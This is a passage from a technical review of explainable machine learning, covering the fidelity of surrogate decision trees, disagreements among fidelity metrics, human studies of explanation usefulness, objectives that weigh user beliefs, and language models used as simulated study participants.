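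Some controls also remove the cases where an explanation would be most useful. To keep predictions identical, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used ordinary apartments on which the two models agreed. This excluded apartments for which the six extra features changed the price noticeably, where someone who could read the larger model might have gained the most. They also point out that people in the two-feature groups had more information about each apartment than the model used, and may have thought the model too simple.

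Dinu and colleagues show every method's output in bar charts, which makes for a fair comparison of the numbers, but a method designed for another kind of display might do better in its own format. Colin and colleagues object to studies that simplify some explanations to make the task easier, because an explanation's complexity is part of what a study should test. Whether to standardize the display therefore depends on whether researchers want to compare the information in the explanations or the tools that people would actually use.

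Having fewer features made a visible model easier to predict in the apartment experiments but made no detectable difference in the Airbnb study, which had similar participants and a similar subject. The tasks were different, however, and Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices could use ranked features to identify the more accurate of two models.

A bank could restore much of the missing context and keep the most important controls by randomly assigning its loan officers to see real explanations, placebos or none for several months. All the officers would use the same model and screen layout, and they could consult colleagues and files as usual. But the decisions would affect real applicants, so the bank could hardly let officers act on placebo explanations. It would have to use past applications or have someone else make the final decision, which would make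 the study less realistic.

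## Building a faithful explanation first and simplifying it afterwards

A well-controlled study can show whether a finished explanation helps people, but not how much fidelity its designers gave up to please earlier participants. Herman's first remedy is for designers to build the most faithful explanation they can, without considering anyone's preferences, and only then adapt it to its readers.

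### How the two steps work

In the first step, designers choose a form of explanation, such as a decision tree, and fit it to match the black box as closely as possible. They may translate the inputs into terms that people can read, such as "number of late payments" in place of a coded column, but they don't simplify anything else. In the second step, they adapt the result to its readers. In Herman's example, CART, a standard algorithm, grows a tree to a depth of 40, so a prediction can take up to 40 yes/no questions. The designers assume that nobody could follow this tree, so they remove everything below depth 10.

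In the lending example, the bank would run thousands of applications through its black box and have CART grow a deep tree that reproduces the decisions. To shorten the tree, it would end every branch after the tenth question at the latest. Each new leaf gives the black box's more common decision for the applicants who reach it. If 60 applicants reach a leaf and the black box refused 45 of them, the leaf says "refuse" and is wrong about the other 15 decisions. The bank can measure the total loss by calculating the tree's fidelity before and after the cut:

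$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the tree, and the term in the sum is 1 when they agree on application $x_i$ and 0 when they don't. The bank should compute this on new applications, because a tree this deep can memorize the ones CART used to grow it. The bank doesn't need to know who repaid, because the tree is only copying a fixed rule.

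Herman lets the second step draw on readers' preferences and expertise in general. A stricter version would let designers only shorten the tree, in steps they fix in advance, and require them to record its fidelity after each cut. People would then influence only where to stop. The numbers in this table are invented. The last column represents results from a forward simulation test, scored against the black box.

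| Depth of tree | Fidelity | Fidelity lost since the previous cut | Decisions people predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | – | 62% |
| 20 | 96% | 2 points | 68% |
| 10 | 93% | 3 points | 78% |
| 5 | 87% | 6 points | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 7 points | 79% |
| 0 (same answer for everyone) | 60% | 20 points | 60% |

The full tree is 98% faithful, but people who use it barely beat the 60% they could get by always naming the more common decision. Cutting the tree from depth 40 to depth 10 lowers fidelity by 5 points and raises people's score by 16. Cutting it further to depth 5 lowers fidelity by another 6 points and raises the score by another 5. At depth 3, people make few mistakes in reading the tree, but they predict the black box less well because the tree is wrong more often.

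The best depth depends on the use. An auditor might want depth 20, while depth 5 might be better for applicants. But if the bank chose depth 3 because participants liked it most, anyone with the table could see that this lowered fidelity by 18 points. A team that had tuned its tree to people's ratings from the start would not know how much fidelity it had lost.

Herman also expects the split to make research cheaper. Researchers working on the first step can use computed scores instead of human studies. Those working on the second can compare different readers and uses while keeping the type of explanation fixed.

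### How human taste gets back in

Designers often choose trees or short formulas because people can read them, so people's preferences already affect the first step. Since a vehicle can include a size limit, the bank could also hide part of the loss from simplifying by choosing "trees of depth 10 or less" and starting its table at 93%. Software settings can have the same effect. According to *s-LIME* (2022), LIME keeps the number of non-zero weights in its formula below a limit, six by default, so someone who uses the default has simplified the explanation before measuring anything.

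Designers can show how much fidelity each type of surrogate model loses by fitting several types without size limits and reporting the fidelity of each. Eshbaugh proposes a "linearity score" for neural networks, which is the $R^2$ of a linear surrogate against the network's outputs. A low score means that any linear explanation will leave out much of what the network does. $R^2$ also corrects a weakness of percentage agreement. If a black box approves 95% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has 95% agreement, but its $R^2$ can't be above 0 because it gives everyone the same output.

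Several explanations may also tie for the highest fidelity. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes that trees with different structures can all serve as surrogates for the same black box. If five trees reach 98% fidelity, a designer may pick the one that looks most sensible, which the first step is supposed to prevent. A tie-breaking rule set in advance would avoid this.

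A shortened tree also may not be the most faithful tree of its depth, since a different set of questions might have been more faithful. CART works from the top down and always picks the question that best separates the decisions at that point, so cutting its tree to depth 10 gives the same result as stopping it at depth 10.

Suppose a black box refuses applicants who have a short credit history and many accounts, or a long history and few accounts, and approves everyone else. Half of the applicants have a short history, and half of each history group have many accounts, so neither fact alone helps predict the decision. The black box ignores late payments, but in all four combinations of history and accounts, guessing "refuse" for people with a recent late payment and "approve" for the rest happens to match its decision 60% of the time. CART will split on late payments first and then need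 two more questions to copy the black box exactly. If the bank cuts this tree to two questions, its fidelity falls to 60%, while a tree that used only history and accounts would have a fidelity of 100%. The shortened tree is also misleading, because its top question is about something the black box doesn't use.

The bank can avoid this by searching for the best tree at each depth instead of cutting down the deepest one. People still don't influence the fitting, and the table works as before. But the search takes much longer for large trees, and the small tree may use different splits from the large one, so readers can't expand a branch to see more detail. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) applies readability constraints while generating the rules. This may produce better short rules, but nobody can tell how much the constraints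 reduce faithfulness without also fitting a version that lacks them.

### Choosing a fidelity score

A tree can score highly in the table and still use different features from the black box, as the uncut tree in the late-payment example does and as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of a bail model did. *s-LIME* describes a check for cases where the black box's important features are known:

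$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|}$$

$F$ is the set of features that matter to the black box, and $G$ is the set that the explanation names. If the black box relies on income, late payments, credit use and account age, and the explanation names income, late payments and postcode, then recall is 2/4 and precision is 2/3. For a real black box, $F$ is unknown. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* mentions internal fidelity as an alternative, which compares the feature attributions of the surrogate with those of the black box. But this works only if the attributions are faithful, which is hard to check.

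Researchers usually check attributions by changing the input and watching the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight scores of this kind and sort them into three groups. Some test whether the attributions predict how much the output changes, some test whether removing the named features changes it, and some test whether the named features are enough to preserve it. Comprehensiveness, the score that Hsia and colleagues inflated with a wrapper, tests removal. Infidelity tests the predicted changes, and sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough:

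$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only the named features})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its decision, $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the input, so $\phi^\top I$ is the change in score that the attributions predict. Good explanations have low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

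In an invented example, a model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal. One explanation includes only late payments, and another includes only credit use.

| | Names late payments | Names credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal with only the named feature | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | **0.30** | 0.60 |
| Probability of refusal without the named feature | 0.80 | 0.65 |
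| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.10 | **0.25** |

Late payments alone contribute more towards a refusal than credit use alone, but the applicant's other features would nearly have led to a refusal without them. Credit use has little effect alone and more in combination with other features. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the scores test different claims, so evaluators should choose the one that fits the explanation's purpose. Here, an applicant who wants to know what to fix would care more about comprehensiveness.

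Evaluators also have to decide what value should replace a feature they remove, since a loan application can't just lack a credit history. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour substituting the values of someone who only just qualified, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo allows this, but their own example substitutes a profile well above average on every feature.

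Scores for judging explanations often disagree. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making heatmaps for an image classifier. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, ranked best on Deletion, which blacks out the most highlighted pixels first and tracks how far the classifier's confidence falls. It ranked worst on Insertion, which adds the same pixels to a blurred image and tracks how far confidence rises. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several scores and any disagreements between them.

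Averaging the scores wouldn't help if all of them are unreliable. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four scores on explanations they knew to be right. They trained a decision tree on pictures of simple shapes and explained each prediction by marking the pixels the tree had checked. Three of the scores should have been 1, but they averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. When the shapes had textured backgrounds instead of black ones, the averages were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23. The likely reason is that these scores are calculated by blacking out parts of the picture. On a textured background, this creates images unlike any the model has seen, so its output may not reflect how it normally works.

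The explanations may not have been as perfect as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assume. Each pixel's weight reflected how well it had separated the training images, which can differ from how much changing that pixel alone alters a particular prediction. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from testing the explanations against something they weren't measuring.

### Do people do better with more faithful explanations?

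A bank that works to make its explanations faithful would want to know whether this helps readers. Several teams have looked for a link by scoring existing explanation methods and checking whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 lay people judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly, mostly with the help of heatmaps or similar photos. They correlated people's accuracy with three common scores for heatmaps. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for one method on photos of everyday things, and between –0.12 and 0.07 otherwise. But the scores measured overlap with boxes that people had drawn around the object, so they measured plausibility rather than fidelity. People could also often see for themselves what was in the photo. They were right 72.6% of the time with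 GradCAM heatmaps, and 72.1% of the time with heatmaps from a program that marks eye-catching objects and ignores the classifier.

In their 2021 study of how well people learn to predict a classifier's outputs, Colin and colleagues scored the fidelity of each explanation method using a measure based on Deletion. Fidelity was only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the highest fidelity. Each task included only six methods, so a single unusual one could produce this pattern. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in one task, so some faithful heatmaps may have failed because they were too complex to read.

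Kares and colleagues had 166 technology graduates look at heatmaps and estimate how often the classifier was right about each of 12 kinds of object. Their estimates were off by 18.1 points on average with GradCAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three methods. Kares and colleagues then tested whether people did better on the objects whose heatmaps had higher fidelity scores. There was a significant link in the expected direction in two of the nine tests, a significant link in the opposite direction in two, and no significant link in five. Even the significant results are uncertain, because the analysis allowed for differences between people but not for some objects being harder to judge than others.

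None of these studies could isolate fidelity, because the methods they compared also produce very different images. GradCAM shows soft coloured patches, Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, and LIME displays whole segments. If people do better with GradCAM, that may be because patches are easier to read. The methods' fidelity scores were also often close together, so any effect of fidelity would be hard to detect.

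Unreliable fidelity scores also make a real effect harder to find. Suppose true fidelity correlates at 0.6 with people's performance, and a computed score correlates at 0.5 with true fidelity. If the score's errors are unrelated to performance, the score will correlate with performance at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

### An experiment that changed only correctness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems by creating both the data and the explanations. Each of their 200 participants saw jagged curves, 200 points long, and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. Every curve contained a 30-point stretch, at a random position, with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B). The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people couldn't find the right stretch by eye. There was no real AI. The researchers assigned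 each curve's class by its added peak or valley and told participants that this was the AI's decision.

A heatmap on each curve marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct group, the heatmap covered the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. The 70% heatmap, for example, was shifted by 9 points. All the heatmaps had the same colours, smoothness and noise, so they differed only in position. Participants practised predicting the AI's answer on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted it for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

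| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average share predicted correctly | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

The averages don't show how divided the fully correct group was. Of its 51 people, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

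Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named this rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. Some may have picked up the pattern without being able to put it into words. The heatmap also showed only where to look, so people had to work out the rule themselves. Colin and colleagues suspect that the same limitation made heatmaps useless for telling two kinds of fox apart, since the highlighted parts of both animals look alike.

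Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. At 55% correctness, their predictions were close to guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. This is a reason to use a prediction test rather than ratings to decide how far to simplify.

### Telling a small effect from no effect

Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues worked out how large a difference they could expect to detect. The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant result if a true effect of a given size exists. With $n$ people in each of two groups, a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold has 80% power for a difference of about

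$$(1.645 + 0.842) \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

In the formula, 1.645 is the threshold for significance, and 0.842 is the extra margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The researchers guessed that scores would spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which gives an SD of 0.173. With 50 people per group, the formula gives 2.487 × 0.173 × 0.2 = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

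A study can miss a real effect, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two groups are equally good. Researchers can instead use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. Baer and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive on both tests. Scores in these groups varied more than planned, so the difference between their averages had a standard error of about 4.2 points. A loss had to be larger than about 6.9 points to be significant, and smaller than about 3.1 points to rule out a true loss of 10. The observed loss of 6.6 points met neither condition. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 14.8, so a modest error in the heatmap may do no harm or a lot of harm. With this much variation,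 the study would have needed roughly 75 people per group to reach its planned power.

Performance fell significantly when correctness dropped from 100% to 70% (14.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). Between 70% and 55%, the loss was only 1.9 points, and the non-inferiority test ruled out a loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which heatmaps are no longer useful and further errors make no difference.

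But people shown heatmaps that were 70% correct already scored within 4.4 points of chance, so their scores had almost no room to fall. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce the same result. On an easier task, where people did well with 70% correct heatmaps, a drop to 55% might lower their scores a great deal.

The experiment gives good evidence that losing fidelity can make an explanation useless, which supports setting the level of fidelity first. The bank can't use it to decide where to cut its tree, because the heatmaps became less faithful by pointing to the wrong place, while a shortened tree mostly loses detail, and 85% overlap is a different quantity from 85% agreement. Every group also saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

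The bank would have to test its own trees on its own readers, which takes more people than designers might expect. In the invented table, people predicted 78% of decisions with the tree of depth 10 and 83% with the tree of depth 5. If scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, the bank would need about 150 people per tree to detect a true 5-point difference with 80% power. It can measure fidelity to within a fraction of a point by running 100,000 applications through the tree and the black box. Its estimate of the fidelity lost by cutting a tree will therefore usually be much more precise than its estimate of what readers gain.

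## Putting the reader into the objective function

Herman's first remedy lets readers influence only the simplification that follows the fitting. Her second includes human factors in the fitting itself. Designers add these factors to the objective function as separate, weighted terms, so that anyone can see how much they count.

### User conviction

Herman gives the example of *user conviction*, the tendency of a person or group to trust their own judgement over the explanation's. She treats it as a number $C$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the squared gaps between what the user expects and what the explanation predicts:

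$$C\sum_i \big(u(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

Here $u(x_i)$ is the output the user expects for input $x_i$, and $g(x_i)$ is the explanation's prediction. The printed formula has no fidelity term. An explanation that minimized it alone would repeat the user's expectations, whatever the model did. Herman means it to extend an existing objective, and the obvious way to complete it, which is not in her paper, is to add the squared gaps between the explanation and the model $f$:

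$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2 + C\sum_i \big(u(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose the black box gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of default and the loan officer expects 0.3. If the explanation can output any number, the total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$g = \frac{0.9 + 0.3C}{1 + C}$$

| User conviction $C$ | Explanation's output | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
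| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At full conviction, the explanation lands halfway between the model and the officer. A small tree can't output any number it likes for each applicant, but the same thing happens to it. For each input, the two squared gaps add up to

$$(1+C)\,\big(g - t\big)^2 + \frac{C}{1+C}\big(f-u\big)^2, \qquad t = \frac{f + Cu}{1+C}$$

The second part doesn't contain $g$, so fitting the tree can't change it. The bank would therefore get the same tree by ignoring the officer's term and fitting to $t$ instead of $f$. In effect, it would be explaining a model that averages its black box with the officer's beliefs.

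### Controlling the bias or building it in

That looks like the problem Herman wanted to solve. But the bank now knows the size of the shift, because it can refit the tree with $C = 0$ and compare the two trees. It can then publish the loss of fidelity.

But $C$ describes the reader, so the designer can't choose it. The most confident officers would get the least faithful explanations, even when those officers are wrong. To control this, the designer would need a second weight, independent of anyone's conviction, that limits how far the explanation may move away from the model.

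Researchers could also record what participants expect before showing them an explanation, estimate how much agreement with those expectations raises its rating, and subtract that amount. This corrects the rating without fitting the explanation to the expectations. In the earlier invented example, where agreement made up 70% of a rating, the correction would put the most faithful explanation back in first place.

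Herman lists three drawbacks of her own remedy. First, any human factor that designers leave out will still influence the results without being noticed. The conviction term, for instance, doesn't cover a liking for familiar features. Second, collecting what people know is expensive and never complete. To use the term as written, the bank would have to ask each officer what they expect for every application in the fitting data, or build a model of the officer. Third, an objective with several competing terms is hard to optimize, which may itself lead to poor explanations.

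For the third problem, Herman points to work by Goh and colleagues that uses constraints. The bank could, for example, require 95% fidelity and consider the officer's expectations only when choosing among trees that meet the requirement. A reader's mistaken belief then couldn't push fidelity below 95%.

### Searching accurate models by reading speed

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, set a minimum of this kind, but for predictive accuracy. They were choosing among models that people can read directly, so there was no fidelity to lose. Their starting point was a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

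$$\max_M \; p(X \mid M)\; p(M)$$

The first factor measures how well model $M$ fits the data $X$. The second, the *prior*, usually encodes a preference the designer specifies, such as one for small trees, but Lage and colleagues measured the prior in studies with people.

They first trained 500 decision trees on each dataset and kept those above an accuracy threshold, a practical way of sampling what other researchers call the Rashomon set. On census data, where the task was predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, the best trees were right 83% of the time and the threshold was 80%. Choosing among the kept trees by human preference could therefore lower accuracy by about three points at most. The best trees for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms were perfect, and the threshold was 95%.

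Participants then did forward simulation with a tree in front of them. A tree scored higher the faster they answered. Testing hundreds of trees would have taken far too long, so a statistical model estimated the response time for each untested tree from trees that used similar features. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{estimated time} - \text{uncertainty of the estimate}$$

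Suppose one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another has an estimate of 22 seconds, give or take 6. Subtracting the margins gives 18 and 16, so the search tests the second tree, because it has a better chance of turning out to be very fast.

Seven machine learning students and postdocs answered questions about the census trees and nine about the mushroom trees, over ten rounds of eight questions. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice probably explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times sped up by only about two seconds. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. If that pattern is real, no single definition of simplicity would have served both tasks. But with so few people, the differences were not statistically significant.

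Lage and colleagues also simulated optimizing the wrong measure of simplicity. For example, the tree with the fewest features could rank poorly by path length. Measuring the right quantity on a few cases often found a better tree than measuring the wrong quantity exactly, which supports using small human studies over precise computed scores.

The results of the small studies still have to be consistent enough to show differences between trees. In a pilot with online workers, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on another, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000 and might have found nothing. Using the same few people throughout reduced the variation, but it also tailored the result to those people.

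This method rewards agreement much less than ratings do, because participants can work out every answer from the tree. However, the score is based only on response time, not accuracy, so a tree whose answers people can guess from their own beliefs would still have an advantage. That was probably a small problem here, as participants were right more than 85% of the time.

The danger is greater if the model is a neural network. Lage and colleagues propose timing people on small local surrogate trees, each with at least 90% fidelity. This method would choose a network by how quickly people can read approximations of it. The researchers tried this only in simulations, without participants.

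### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A designer could learn once what slows readers down and put that into the objective function, instead of timing people on every candidate. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this for sets of rules. They wrote the rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had worked out what different aliens like to eat or which medicines they need. For example, a rule might recommend spices to a calm alien. People have no existing beliefs about alien diets, so participants had little to rely on except the rules.

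The researchers recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and weren't distracted. Each person predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, and judged whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of complexity on how long people took to answer correctly.

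| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Conditions repeated once more | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | –13.0 | –7.9 |

New concepts slowed people down most. Both results about concepts were statistically significant in both settings after correction for the number of tests, but the results for repetition were not. Judging by the paper's p-values, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicines, although the paper gives the setting as recipes in its text.

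The last row surprised the researchers. Giving a recurring condition a name makes the rules shorter and tidier, but people were faster when each rule spelled the condition out, perhaps because they didn't have to look up the definition. A name that readers already know, like "late payer", might not slow them down as much.

These figures could replace LIME's complexity term $\Omega(g)$, which usually just counts features. Suppose a designer defines one new concept to remove four lines. By the recipe estimates, the new concept adds 5.9 seconds and removing the lines saves 4.0, so the shorter explanation takes longer to use. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate experiments. The designer would also be optimizing only for speed, because none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first, so participants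 probably spent more time on harder explanations instead of making more mistakes.

People generally rated tasks as more difficult when they took longer to respond. Perhaps ratings are more trustworthy when readers have no prior beliefs that an explanation could confirm. Another possible reason is that the workers were paid per task, so anything that slowed them down cost them money.

This method separates understanding from agreement more cleanly than the others here, because it gives participants almost nothing to agree with. For the same reason, a bank can't use it to learn how strongly its loan officers' beliefs will affect how they read a real explanation.

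### Simulating how people read attributions

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built computer models of how people reason with explanations. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output on data such as the chemistry of wines. Some displays showed feature attributions as bars pointing towards or against a prediction. Others showed only "importance", which leaves out the features that counted against the prediction.

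The students used four main strategies. Some added up the bars. Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember a case with similar values. Others ignored the explanation and compared cases on a few features they had decided were relevant. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, which is a mistake because a feature can be equally important in cases with opposite predictions.

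For the strategies that depend on memory, CoAX gives each remembered case a weight:

$$S = \frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

Here $d$ is how different the remembered case is from the new one, $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw it, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the person favours close matches. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. The probability of an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. CoAX also drops cases that have faded too far from memory. A person who can see the bars can add them up without relying on memory.

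Rawshan and colleagues then collected 72 test answers from each of 335 people online and worked out which strategy best fitted each session. On the income data, simulated groups reproduced the human groups' scores closely, with a correlation of 0.988 across types of explanation and 0.952 across 11 combinations of explanation and strategy. But these are correlations between averages, and the researchers had fitted the simulations to the same people, so they don't show that CoAX could predict the result of a new study.

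CoAX's fit to individual answers was more modest. When people saw attributions, CoAX typically assigned a probability of about 73% to the answer a person chose, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine learning models and 50% for guessing. CoAX also has more adjustable settings, which make it easier to fit any set of answers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower values are better, penalizes these extra settings. CoAX's BIC was slightly better for people who saw no explanation (26.0 against 26.7) or only importance scores (25.8 against 27.0), but for people who saw attributions it was worse than a small neural network's (25.7 against 21.3).

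CoAX is more useful for showing how people reach their answers. Apart from those who seemed to be guessing, everyone who could see attributions appeared to be adding them up. When the researchers took the attributions away, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the dataset, still seemed to use what they had learned from them. The rest switched to a strategy that ignores explanations. People can therefore score well with attributions on the screen just by adding them up.

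CoAX doesn't represent agreement and has no setting for what readers believed beforehand. The researchers hid the meaning of the predictions behind neutral labels to keep such beliefs out. They suggest that a later version could weight features to reflect a reader's social values, which would bring it closer to Herman's proposal.

Rawshan and colleagues also suggest that developers could train explanation methods on CoAX's simulated answers. This would be risky because a method that drew one long bar towards the model's output, whatever the reason for that output, would get perfect scores from simulated readers who add up bars. They warn of Goodhart's law and say that conclusions still need real participants.

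### Language models as participants

A language model can take the place of a participant without anyone having to describe how people reason. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested 14 models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, as participants in adapted versions of five earlier human studies.

Kenny and colleagues compared rankings instead of raw scores. In four of the studies, they checked whether the language models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and –1 means the reverse.

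| Subject of the study | What participants did | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned from examples, then classified new cases | 0.71 | –0.50 to 1.00 |
| Reliance | Judged people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Engagement | Said how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Model improvement | Edited training data to make a diabetes model more accurate | 0.57 | –0.50 to 1.00 |
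| Loan refusals | Said whether they would follow a plan to get a loan | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three items has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct order half the time. Exact matches are better evidence. Eight of the 14 models got the teaching order exactly right, where chance would give about two, but only four did so for reliance. The loan figure instead shows that language models, like people in the original study, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. Nobody compared the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

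Doing well in one study also didn't guarantee doing well in another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly for teaching and reliance but scored –0.50 on model improvement.

### When a substitute preserves the ranking

A language model can get every score wrong and still rank explanations correctly, just as two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which room is warmer. Let $\mu_i$ be the average human score with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. Kenny and colleagues show that the order of two explanations is safe if

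$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In the human teaching study, people shown how to change an example so that its label flipped were right 63.6% of the time, and people told which feature had partly caused the label were right 61.4% of the time. The language model's scores will put the two explanations in the same order unless its errors favour the second by 2.2 points or more. If it scores 20 points too high on both, the order stays the same. If it scores 17 points too high on the first and 20 on the second, it gets 80.6% and 81.4%, and the worse explanation ranks higher.

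Checking this requirement takes the human scores that the substitute is supposed to make unnecessary. Designers can still expect more success when the gap in human scores is large. Across 26 pairs of experimental conditions, Kenny and colleagues found that language models agreed with people more often the larger that gap was.

Unfortunately, large gaps are also the ones that a small human study can detect. If scores varied as much as in the earlier sample-size example, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, confirming a 2.2-point gap would take about 765 people per group. Replacing people with a language model would save the most money on small gaps like this one, but the model is least reliable there. Collecting more responses from the model doesn't solve this. With 100 responses, the models recovered about 93% of the comparisons in their own full results, but those results could still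 differ from people's.

Other research finds that language models are better at reproducing the direction of an effect than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants are more accurate than real ones. It also cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which the same description of a person produced different behaviour in different models. So a bank couldn't assume that telling a language model to act as a loan officer would give it a loan officer's biases.

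High accuracy without explanations is a particular problem for tests of explanations. Kenny and colleagues ran a second reliance task, in which participants matched biographies to professions. The language models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers very little, and the researchers left the task out of their main results. This problem will probably affect more tasks as models get better.

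The five studies also measure different things. In the teaching study, participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases, so an explanation couldn't succeed just by being agreeable. The engagement study measured how well an explanation persuaded people to see a film, and the language models matched people best on this measure. A model that can stand in for people there has learned what they find persuasive, so a designer who optimized for its answers could repeat Herman's loop with only some computing time.

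None of the five studies compared a faithful explanation with an equally convincing unfaithful one. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of a bail model would make a good test. If a language model judged them trustworthy, as the law students did, it would be imitating readers accurately, so a bank couldn't rely on it to check whether an explanation was true.

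## When interpretability costs accuracy in theory

A readable model needs no separate explanation, but it might be worse at predicting who will repay a loan. Some researchers treat this loss of accuracy as a law of machine learning, and others say there is no good evidence for it. Theory shows what the answer depends on, but it can't settle the question for a particular dataset.

### Where the idea of a tradeoff comes from

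Breiman (2001) compared single decision trees with random forests. He had helped create CART, the algorithm used to grow the single trees, and later invented random forests. A random forest is a large collection of trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on every case. The table shows each method's error rate on new cases for five of his ten datasets.

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
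|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

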